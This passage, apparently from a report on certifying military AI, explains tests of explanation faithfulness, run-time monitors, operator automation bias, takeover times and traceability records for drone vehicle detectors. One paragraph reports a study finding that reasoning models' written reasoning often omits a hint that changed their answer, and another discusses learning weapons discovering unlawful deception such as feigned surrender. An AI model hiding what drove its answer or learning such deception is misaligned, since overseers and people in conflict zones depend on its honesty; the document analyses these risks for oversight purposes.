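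In remove-and-retrain tests, if two parts of the input carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that the scores have a persistent bias related to how blurry the explanation maps are. The main objection for a certifier is that the procedure examines newly trained networks, whereas the certificate concerns the one on the drone.

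Even with a fixed measure, the same tool can do well on one task and badly on another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied two widely used tools, SHAP and LIME, to groups of models that perform about equally well. On data about California house prices, both failed the faithfulness check 6% of the time. On data about wine quality, SHAP failed it 26% of the time and LIME 20%. To show that its explanations are faithful, a supplier therefore has to test the tool on the model it is selling, even if the tool is well known.

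For the vehicle detector, a usable requirement might be that in at least 90 of 100 new pictures, hiding the highlighted 5% lowers the score more than hiding a random patch of the same size. The testers would have to decide beforehand what replaces the hidden pixels. Filling the gap with nearby ground texture would probably be fairer than filling it with a black rectangle.

### Randomising the weights

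Another kind of test damages the model instead of the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. They replaced the weights of trained networks, the parameters set by training, with random numbers, working layer by layer from the output until no trained weights remained. After each step they made a new map and compared it with the original.

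Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps did not change, however much of the network the researchers randomised. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture and involves no training. GradCAM passed, as did plain gradients, which measure how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly.

For other methods, the result depended on how the researchers examined the maps. With Integrated Gradients, a bird's shape was still recognisable in the map after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the network's answer, were scrambled almost at once. An analyst who judged the maps by eye might have accepted an explanation of a network that could no longer recognise birds.

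In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them with more than 95% accuracy. The network did no better than guessing on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of these tests depend on the images used, which makes the tests less decisive. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. If most training images have a single object in the middle, a map that outlines this object may be correct and still look much like the map of a random network.

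A certifier could still use the test to reject an unsuitable tool. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to the kind of network that would find vehicles. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scored it by randomising ten layers, correlating the maps from before and after, and subtracting the absolute correlation from one. A buyer could set a minimum score, such as 0.8, but would want more than the 32 pictures per run that this study used. Passing is weak evidence, though. A tool that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass easily, because its maps would change completely with the weights.

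### What attribution scores can't show

Many tools give each input feature a number, called an attribution, for its contribution to the output. SHAP averages how much the prediction changes when a feature becomes known, over all combinations of the other features. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. People often chose these methods for their mathematical properties. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods with two of these properties, completeness and linearity, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

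A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

Two imaginary detectors that look only at the length of a shadow show the problem. The baseline image has no shadow, and the image being explained has a four-metre shadow. Detector A's score rises steadily with length, from 0.2 with no shadow to 0.7 at four metres and higher beyond that. Detector B gives the same two scores, but it peaks at 0.9 for a three-metre shadow and then falls. Because there is only one feature, completeness forces its attribution to equal the change in score from the baseline, which is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for both detectors.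 A slightly longer shadow would raise A's score and lower B's, but an analyst who sees only the 0.5 can't tell which detector produced it.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user has to decide between two possible behaviours of a model near a given input, using only the attribution. Call the probability of recognising one behaviour the sensitivity and of recognising the other the specificity, each for the least favourable model that behaves that way. Then

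specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gets 50% on both, which already reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the attributions can be guaranteed to do better than chance.

The result holds when the feature varies continuously around the input and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that interests the user, such as the missing shadow in the example. The user must also be unable to rule out models that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions are correct. The theorem covers the worst case, so SHAP may still be right about a particular detector, but the user can't know this from the attributions.

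Bilodeau and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training produces models for which the methods work better. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested whether the attributions could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near an input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas an analyst would look at whole regions, so they probably understate what an attribution map can convey.

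Researchers have since extended the negative results and suggested ways round them. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if the models that fit both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex set than those that fit the prediction alone. By this standard, even gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a smooth function. They become informative if the supplier also guarantees that the model's output changes only gently, or that the explanation holds for a whole region around the input. The proofs concern tabular data, but a certifier could ask the supplier of an image detector for the same kinds of guarantee.

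Retraining can also change an explanation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if two features carry nearly the same information, training the same model again with a different random start can reverse their order of importance. They report such instability in 68% of 77 public data sets. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models brought reversals below 1%, but equivalent features then come out as ties. The paper misstates Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, so its broader claims call for some caution, but the basic point seems sound. For example, trucks in a desert nearly always come with sharp shadows, so one version of the detector may rely on the truck and the next on the shadow, with no change in the test score.

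Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question and then running the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would reveal with over 90% probability whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark, if its output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A tester who suspects the shadow can avoid most of these runs by editing it out of a few hundred pictures and counting how many trucks the detector then misses. This doesn't explain the detector in general, but a certificate can state the result as a number with a pass mark.

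### Experiments with people

Tests of faithfulness do not measure whether explanations help analysts. An experiment on helpfulness would show trained analysts a detector's marks, some of them wrong, and give explanations to half of the analysts. It would then compare how many wrong marks each group rejects. Overall accuracy can rise even as analysts accept more wrong marks. Suppose 90% of the marks are correct. Without explanations, analysts accept 90% of the correct marks and 40% of the wrong ones, so 87% of their decisions are correct. With explanations, they accept 97% of the correct marks and 60% of the wrong ones, so 91% of their decisions are correct, but they accept 50% more wrong marks. If the marks feed into targeting, a requirement should limit the share of wrong marks that analysts accept.

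In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

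Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something similar in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, also from 2021. In their experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some could see how the model worked and others saw only its estimates. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

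Under the explainability requirement proposed earlier, analysts have to predict where the detector will miss vehicles. The apartment experiments suggest that people can learn to predict a model and still fail to catch its errors, so an armed force should probably test both abilities. The participants were not trained analysts, and soldiers who work with one detector for months may do better, or may come to rely on it too much.

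### The reasons that language models give

A language model can explain its output in plain sentences, which makes it easier to overlook that a convincing explanation may not be faithful. A model asked why it rated a village as hostile might answer that it relied on two patrol reports. That answer is also generated text, and the model might have given the same rating without the reports.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tests whether models that take both pictures and text can predict how they would answer with a different set of inputs. The test asks a model to commit to the answer it would give without the picture, for example, then supplies only the text and compares the two answers. An inspector could do the same with the patrol reports by asking what rating the model would give without them, then removing them and comparing the ratings. A match shows only that the model's account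 agrees with its behaviour. The paper makes no claim about the model's internal computation, and it cites an objection that tests of this kind measure self-consistency more than faithfulness.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer might take this as a record of how they reached the answer. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether it is one in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. So in most of these cases, a reviewer who read the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or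 worse, which is a reason to repeat the test on each version that NATO staff use. The test suits certification because it produces a rate for which a buyer can set a minimum.

The same experiment shows that reviewers can learn something useful from written reasoning that mentions a bad reason, but should not treat reasoning that mentions only good reasons as evidence that there were no others.

### Records that an inspector can check

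Traceability requires ordinary inspection, most of which can be done without a theory of how neural networks work. For the vehicle detector, an inspector could check the following records. The thresholds are illustrative.

- Data: For 100 training images chosen at random, the developer can show who recorded each one, where and when, and which versions of the data set contain it. The inspector also checks that none of the test images are in the training data.
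- Labels: The developer has kept the labelling instructions and the name of the person who marked each image. Someone else marks 500 vehicles again and disagrees with the original labels in no more than 2% of cases.
- Code: Using only the stored data, code and settings, an engineer from outside the team trains the detector again. On the same test images, its miss rate is within 0.3 percentage points of the original.
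- Model identifier: The file on every drone is identical to the file that the testers approved.
- Links from requirements to tests: For every requirement, there is a test result that names the version tested, and that version is the one in use.
- Logs of use: For every flight, the log contains the images, the detector's output, the cut-off score and the version number.

Any of these checks can fail, and some failures would be serious. For example, if the file on one drone differs from the approved file, the test results for the approved version do not apply to that drone. Inspectors can compare files with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single parameter almost certainly changes the hash, so inspectors do not have to compare millions of numbers or rely on file names.

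Links between requirements and tests often break when a project changes something. If the developer retrains the detector in March but last tested it in snow in January, the project has no snow result for the new version. A simple measure is the share of requirements with a passing result for the version in use. It should be 100%, and a computer can calculate it after every update.

The code check is probably more than most projects can manage. Training involves random choices, and a second attempt rarely gives the same parameters, so the engineer has to compare test results instead. The check is also expensive for large models. But it shows whether the records are complete, because a missing setting or an undocumented batch of images will often stop the engineer or change the result.

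### Reproducing past outputs

The share of past outputs that an inspector can reproduce may be the most useful single measure of traceability, because it tests the archive, the version numbers and the stored model at once.

The earlier traceability requirement was success with 50 images out of 50. By the same formula that determines how many vehicles to test, this shows at 95% confidence that at least 94% of all outputs are reproducible. If 2% of outputs are not reproducible, a sample of 50 will include none of them about 36% of the time. Raising the sample to 149 reduces that chance to 5%. The inspector should also choose flights from an independent list, such as the airfield's log. A sample drawn from the archive can't include flights whose records have disappeared, and records are most likely to disappear when a drone crashes or loses its connection.

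Scores are hard to reproduce exactly because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Processors that do many calculations in parallel may not always add in the same order. The difference is tiny, but if a shed scores almost exactly the cut-off, the detector may mark it on one run and not on the next. A requirement should therefore allow a small difference in scores and treat a changed mark as a failure unless the score was within that margin of the cut-off.

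The problem is larger with language models because most services choose words partly at random, so staff may get a different summary of the same intelligence report each time. The log then has to contain the summary itself, along with the instructions, the documents supplied, the model version and the settings. Testing reproduction means checking whether repeated runs lead to the same conclusion, and somebody has to define what counts as the same.

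Good records help investigators find out what went wrong with a detector and which other results came from the same faulty version, but they don't improve the detector itself.

### Models from suppliers that disclose little

When an armed force buys a model, the supplier often keeps the training data, the labels and the training code. If the supplier delivers the model as a file, the buyer can calculate its hash, store it, rerun it and randomise its weights to test an explanation tool. But without the training data, the buyer can't check whether its test images were in that data or whether someone planted misleading examples there. If a detector confuses ambulances with army trucks, investigators can describe the error but can't find out whether the data had too few ambulances or too many wrong labels.

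If the supplier offers the model only as an online service, the buyer doesn't have its parameters. The supplier may update the model under the same name, and once it withdraws an old version, nobody outside the company can reproduce that version's outputs. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to provide a fixed version, give notice before any change, and leave a copy of retired versions with a third party for several years. Without such terms, a project that uses the service would fail the reproduction requirement, however careful its staff are.

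Explanations from such a supplier are also hard to check. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only the model's decisions and explanations for a sample of cases. It assumes that each explanation describes the model's behaviour in a region around the case, so the auditor needs other cases from that region to check it. If the region is small, the sample may contain none. Suppose the model uses 20 independent features and each explanation covers half the usual range of each feature. The region then contains about one case in a million, because (1/2)^20 is roughly 0.000001, so the auditor would have to look at about a million cases to find one more that tests the explanation.

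This calculation applies to people who can't choose the inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that successful auditing needs a third party with more access, possibly to the full model or the training data. For a NATO buyer, the right to run the model on altered pictures of its choosing would be more useful than any number of explanations written by the supplier.

### Accuracy, secrecy and the case against requiring explanations

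Some defence researchers argue that NATO should treat explainability as desirable but not as a condition for use, even in autonomous weapons. They call a system traceable if people can link an output to its inputs, and explainable if people can also express that link in terms they understand. They point out that NATO asks only for "appropriately" understandable applications, and suggest that for some systems the appropriate level could be zero.

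Their first reason is accuracy. If a neural network that nobody can explain finds targets more accurately than a simpler system, insisting on the simpler one may lead to civilian deaths. On this view, an explanation mainly helps people understand an error afterwards, whereas accuracy prevents the error. The argument is strong when developers must choose between accuracy and explainability, but researchers dispute how often they must. It also undervalues explanations produced before deployment. If hiding shadows reveals that the detector depends on them, which an accuracy test on sunny pictures would not, the developer can add pictures taken under cloud before anyone relies on the system.

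They also argue that people come to trust systems that work, with or without an explanation, as doctors do with some diagnostic software. People probably do behave this way, but experience justifies trust only in the conditions where they gained it. A unit that has come to trust a detector over a summer, for example, has little reason to trust it in snow.

The most specifically military objection to producing a detailed account of what the detector looks for is that spies could steal it and an enemy could learn how to hide a truck. Some protections against tampering also work only while the enemy doesn't know about them. But an enemy who captures a drone can run the same experiments on its model, so without an account, NATO may know less about the model's weaknesses than its opponent does. Cryptographers have long designed systems on the assumption that the enemy knows how they work. Networks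 for finding vehicles don't meet that standard today, which is a reason to keep test results secret but also makes it important for the owner to have them.

Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle to publishing records than to inspecting them. NATO can withhold a detector's records from the public and still show them to an inspector with the right clearance. Inspection has practical difficulties, because few people with clearance also understand machine learning, and Allies may not want to show one another where their training images came from. An Ally that won't share the images could let a national inspector examine them and report only the results of each check, such as the share of disputed labels.

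Even these researchers see a possible exception in weapons that learn deception. Camouflage and decoys are lawful, but it is unlawful to kill or wound soldiers by pretending to surrender. A system that learns tactics by trial and error could discover either kind of trick, since both help it win. The researchers think keeping such a system within the law seems to require understanding how it arrives at its strategies. Simulation tests can show that it doesn't feign surrender in the situations the testers thought of. For other situations, someone would have to explain what the system had learned, and the available methods have the weaknesses described above.

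## Trials of monitors, operators and shutdown for governability

Good records help investigators after a failure. Governability is about whether people can notice a failure and limit the damage while the system is still running. NATO's wording combines three abilities, and each needs its own test. For the vehicle detector, the measures might look like this (the limits are illustrative):

| Part of the principle | What testers measure | The detector fails if |
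|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human-machine interaction | Share of the detector's wrong marks that analysts accept | Analysts accept more than 20% of them |
| Detecting unintended consequences | Share of flights outside the operating conditions that trigger an alarm, and false alarms per hour | Fewer than 95% trigger one, or there is more than one false alarm an hour |
| Disengaging or deactivating | Time from the start of a fault until the system is in a safe state | This takes longer than the fault takes to cause harm |

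### What a run-time monitor checks

The detector gives each of its marks a confidence score, but these scores may not be enough without a separate run-time monitor. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for detectors that use laser scanners, notes that detectors can be confident and wrong, and that a missed object may leave no candidate detection at all, and so no score to check.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) divide monitors into three types and build one of each for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft.

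One type of monitor checks the operating conditions. For the runway network, it compares the aircraft's position and angle with fixed ranges, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 10 degrees of roll. Engineers can verify rules this simple, and a certifier could approve them. The rules can cover only what the sensors measure. The operating conditions also required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check for fog because the data contained nothing about the weather. Dario and colleagues compared the training images with the same ranges and removed those outside them before training, which left only 7,868 of 12,212 (about 64%). A buyer could ask a supplier for the same comparison.

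Another type of monitor looks for unusual inputs by measuring each picture's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges. It raises an alarm if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training pictures. Adding checks tends to add false alarms. If each of the four limits excludes 1% of normal pictures, together they reject between 1% and 4%, depending on how many pictures fail more than one check.

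The third type examines the network itself. For each object the network detects, the monitor compares values from the layer just before the output with those from correct detections in training. It can detect problems in images that look ordinary. But it only checks the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to compare when the network draws none, a problem that *TRIM* describes.

For the trial, Dario and colleagues used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that the network had not seen. They added brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise at three strengths each, which produced another 33,180 pictures. They left the position data unchanged, so the first monitor could not detect these faults and detection depended on the other two. Testers of military systems could copy this design, since it shows which faults each monitor misses.

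They score a monitor by its safety gain (dangerous pictures it filters out), its residual hazard (dangerous pictures it lets through) and its availability cost (harmless pictures it rejects). A picture counts as dangerous if the network makes any mistake in it. A requirement needs to limit at least residual hazard and availability cost, because a monitor that rejects every picture has no residual hazard but leaves the operator without a detector.

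### A monitor for missed people

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether YOLOv8, a version of the YOLO detector, has missed a person in an image. Missed detections are the failures that matter most to a patrol. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal values with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and rejects the image if the two diverge.

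They developed the monitor on about 64,000 everyday photographs of people, labelled by whether YOLOv8 had found everyone, and tested it on 2,693 others containing 10,777 people. They set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on separate data. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the test photographs and 84.5% of those in the photographs the monitor accepted. With three standard methods that look only for unusual inputs, the figure for accepted photographs was between 65.1% and 65.5%. Many of the misses probably occurred in ordinary photographs, where there was nothing unusual to detect.

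The monitor helped much less when conditions changed. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same threshold and tried six other kinds of picture, including sketches, cartoons and bad-weather scenes. On average, YOLOv8 found 34.2% of the people in the accepted pictures, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. They conclude that the figure is about 85% on both familiar and new kinds of picture, but their results table doesn't support that for the new ones. The weather result is the most relevant to military drones, and there the monitor raised the share from 66.1% to 71.4%, about a quarter of the improvement it achieved on familiar photographs. The monitor is itself a learned component, so a certifier should expect its performance to change with conditions, just as a detector's does.

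These figures also leave out the rejected pictures. A requirement should specify whether someone must look at those pictures or the patrol must wait.

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can have good detection rates and still produce mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Suppose 1% of images fall outside the operating conditions, and the monitor catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 images, 100 are outside the conditions and the monitor raises an alarm for 95 of them. It also raises an alarm for 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. The share of alarms that are correct is

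95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct. A test set in which half of the images are outside the conditions would hide the problem, because 95% of the alarms would be correct.

If the drone sends one image per second, the operator gets an alarm about every 17 seconds, including about 178 false alarms per hour. An operator watching four drones gets an alarm about every four seconds. The limit of one false alarm per hour in the table above is about 180 times stricter than a 5% false-alarm rate.

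In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss and colleagues gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine, depending on the group. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be genuine. If operators did the same when 16% of alarms were genuine, a lower share than any in the experiment, and could not tell correct alarms from false ones, they would respond to about 15 of the 95 correct alarms. The monitor catches 95% of the bad images, but the monitor and operator together would catch about 15%. A supplier who tests the monitor without an operator will report only the 95%.

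Checking images by eye has a similar weakness. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Developers can reduce false alarms by having the monitor sound an alarm only after it flags several images in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three images would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.0125% and the detection rate from 95% to about 86%, and nearly 99% of alarms would be correct. The real gain would be smaller because errors in successive images are rarely independent. A strange roof that triggers the monitor once will probably do so again a second later. Waiting for three images also delays the alarm by two seconds. For conditions that engineers can state as rules, such as altitude or time of day, a simple check on the drone's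 instruments should produce far fewer false alarms than a judgement about each image.

Testers should count flights rather than images when they measure detection, because the 3,600 images from a foggy hour record a single event. By the formula used earlier for missed vehicles, the monitor must go 59 separate flights without a miss to show, at 95% confidence, that it catches at least 95% of such events.

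### Operators who accept wrong advice

An operator may also fail to act because the system seems to be working. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

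These were students, and trained operators may do better, but the effect also appears outside laboratory tests with cockpit displays. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice that supposedly came from either a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little about it were the most likely to rely on it too much. This tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A one-hour introduction for new analysts could therefore make them rely on AI too much, so a unit should test its analysts after training to check that it worked.

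A usable test would mix a known number of wrong marks, say 50 in 500, into an ordinary shift and count how many the analysts accept. The same analysts should also search similar images without the detector, because a high error rate might otherwise mean only that the images were hard. The test should include vehicles that the detector missed as well as false marks, since the students with the aid fell furthest behind those without it on events that the aid had not mentioned. Adding explanations to the display is not a safe remedy, since in the experiments described earlier they made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

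### How long people need to take over

The best evidence on takeover time comes from research on self-driving cars. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator, travelling at 70 miles per hour, to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers were only watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang and colleagues, combined 129 studies, many with more urgent situations, and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds.

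For a requirement, the spread of takeover times matters more than the average. If a unit has five seconds and the median operator takes 4.6, nearly half of the takeovers may come too late. The governability requirement proposed earlier therefore counts successful trials (57 out of 60 within 30 seconds) instead of averaging the times. It also requires the correct action, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding why the automation disengaged.

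A car is an easier case than most military systems because the driver sees the road directly and controls only one vehicle. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, point out that more capable and interactive AI has challenged the older picture of a human supervising a machine that does a well-defined task. An analyst who works with a language model all day may never take over at a clear moment that a trial could time.

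*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, describes four years of work by HFM-330, a group in the NATO Science and Technology Organization that studied meaningful human control. Boardman and McNeish work at Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, but their paper does not represent British policy. The group defined control as the ability to make informed choices in time to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. Its work built on six dimensions: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to do so, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do.

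The group then drafted example requirements from these dimensions, for use in design and acceptance tests. One is that a system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. The square brackets are in the original, and each project has to replace them with a number. Boardman and McNeish expect the acceptance tests to involve real users in live or simulated conditions. The draft requirement is closer to being testable than anything in NATO's published documents on the review board, but no system can fail it until a project supplies the number. For the vehicle detector, that number could be the 30 seconds in the earlier requirement.

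Their paper also discusses "nominal human control", in which a project includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy and gives them little real influence. The position of an operator who has an off switch but gets an alarm every four seconds is close to this.

### The time inequality

A stop function works only if

detection time + decision time + time to act < time to harm

Testers can measure or estimate each of these quantities, and the inequality can fail for slow systems as well as fast ones.

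An AI logistics planner might assign fuel to convoys each evening, for departure 12 hours later. When it sends fuel to the wrong depot, staff have those 12 hours to correct the plan. If they review the plan every four hours, take an hour to decide and need half an hour to issue new orders, the correction takes at most 5.5 hours. If they review it only once a day, detection alone can take 24 hours, and the trucks will have left. A second daily review might catch the error in time, but a faster off switch would not help.

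Missile defence leaves much less time. A missile flying at 700 metres per second that the radar picks up seven kilometres away arrives in ten seconds. Suppose the system has to launch an interceptor within four seconds to hit it at a safe distance. An operator who suspects that the object is a friendly aircraft has those four seconds to cancel the launch. If the monitor needs one second to raise an alarm, the operator takes the 2.7 seconds of the average driver, and cancelling takes half a second, the total is 4.2 seconds, which is too long. Identifying an aircraft is also harder than taking hold of a steering wheel. Delaying the launch would not solve the problem, because the object may be a missile.

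Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision may not be feasible in such cases, and give point defence as an example. It may also fail because communications are down or one person has too many systems to watch. That leaves control in advance, in which commanders limit where, when and against what the system may act, and set conditions in which it must abort. Testers can check these limits, for example by presenting the system with an object outside its permitted sector and seeing whether it launches. NATO's summary of the symposium where they presented the paper warns against letting human factors become "the first victim of speed (again)".

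Detection time is easy to underestimate because it starts when the fault starts, not when the alarm sounds. If a group of AI agents breaks into another organisation's network and their owner finds out a week later, the agents will have run for a week after the break-in, even if a switch then stops them within a second.

### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance can switch control automatically when people are too slow to do it. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, runs the system in normal use. A simple monitor checks a few safety limits, and if the system is about to cross one, a simple backup controller takes over and brings it to a safe state. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly and need much less confidence in the complex controller. This design resembles Littlewood and Rushby's pairing of a complex part with one so simple that it may contain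 no faults.

Consider a drone steered by a network that must never fly over a village. The backup controller can do only one thing, which is to brake and hover. The monitor has to hand over while there is still room to stop, at a distance from the boundary of at least

d = v·t + v²/(2a) + e

where v is the drone's speed, t the delay before braking starts, a the braking rate and e the possible error in the measured position. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, braking of 4 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, d is 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres. At 30 metres per second it is 132.5 metres, so a monitor with a fixed limit of 65 metres would let the faster drone overshoot the boundary by up to 67.5 metres. The calculation does not depend on how the network makes its decisions, and nobody has to retest the monitor and backup from scratch each time the developer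 retrains the network, as long as the drone itself doesn't change. There is no human decision time in it either.

The guarantee holds only if the numbers used to calculate it are right. If a strong tailwind halves the braking rate, the drone needs 115 metres at the lower speed, so engineers have to assume the worst braking they expect. They also have to decide what happens when the drone loses its position signal. Treating a missing signal as a breach of the limit is the cautious choice, but in an area with heavy jamming it could keep the drone from flying at all. A requirement should also limit unnecessary handovers, the equivalent of false alarms, because a unit whose drone stops to hover every few minutes will want to disable the monitor.

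The aviation standard for this arrangement is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems Containing Complex Functions Using Run-Time Assurance*. ASTM International first issued it for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and widened it to aircraft systems in general in 2021. It sets out how the monitor, the switch and the backup should fit together but leaves the safety limits to each project, so a certificate that cites it should also list the limits. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works similarly, although it backs up a pilot rather than a network. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls it upright and pulls up.

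A certifier can test such a system by injecting faults. In a simulator, testers could run several thousand flights with different winds and starting points, replace the network's commands with the worst possible ones, such as full speed towards the village, and count the boundary crossings. Any crossing would be a failure. Testers would then fly the real drone to check that its brakes and sensors match the simulation.

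Run-time assurance works well for flight because a few measured quantities define what is safe. It is much less useful for the vehicle detector, because no simple program can check whether there is a truck under the trees. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. A backup controller can keep the drone away from the village, but it can't find a truck that the detector missed. The fallback for detection is analysts searching by eye, so the unit has to measure how many vehicles they find without the detector and give them enough practice to keep that figure from falling.

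## Case reports of principles applied to defence projects

Defence organisations have applied responsible-AI principles to their projects mainly through questionnaires, signed statements and reviews by senior staff, and much less through tests like those above. Their published accounts explain who judges a project and what evidence the judges want. The accounts rarely mention a project that did badly, and they do not compare assessed systems with unassessed ones.

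### The American toolkit

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released a Responsible AI Toolkit on 14 November 2023 to help project teams apply the department's five principles. The launch notice, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), describes the toolkit as a key deliverable of the department's strategy for responsible AI. Teams use it online and follow a procedure called SHIELD, named for its six activities: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect via continuous monitoring.

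The procedure centres on "statements of concern", which CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* defines as short factual statements that identify risks. For the vehicle detector, a team might write that the training images contain no snow, so the detector may miss vehicles in winter. The team then plans how to reduce the risk and returns to the statement as the project develops. This is a good way to find out what needs testing, but unless someone adds a threshold, the team could add 50 snowy pictures to the training data and close the matter without measuring whether the detector now finds more vehicles.

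Much of the evidence consists of documents. CDAO's slide presentation *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* gives examples such as harms analyses, impact assessments, lists of common failures, and model cards, which are short descriptions of what a model is for and how well it works. A buyer can learn much more from a model card that includes honest test results than from one that only describes the model's purpose.

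The project team does the judging itself, with contributions from managers, developers, buyers, lawyers and users. In September 2025 Johnson (2025), the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, presented a version for rapid deployment that shows only the most essential questions. He also presented filters that select questions by a person's role. His slides list a mapping to other standards, including the military's standard for system safety. The mapping could save work by letting a team use one snow test for both its safety file and its responsible-AI assessment.

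A project cannot fail the assessment. In the toolkit's guide to risk, CDAO states that the questions are "not intended to serve as go/no-go criteria", nor as an authority to operate, the formal permission to put a system into use. A team that records that its detector is unreliable has completed the assessment just as well as a team whose detector works. Someone else may decide to stop the project because of the team's answers, but that decision is not part of the toolkit.

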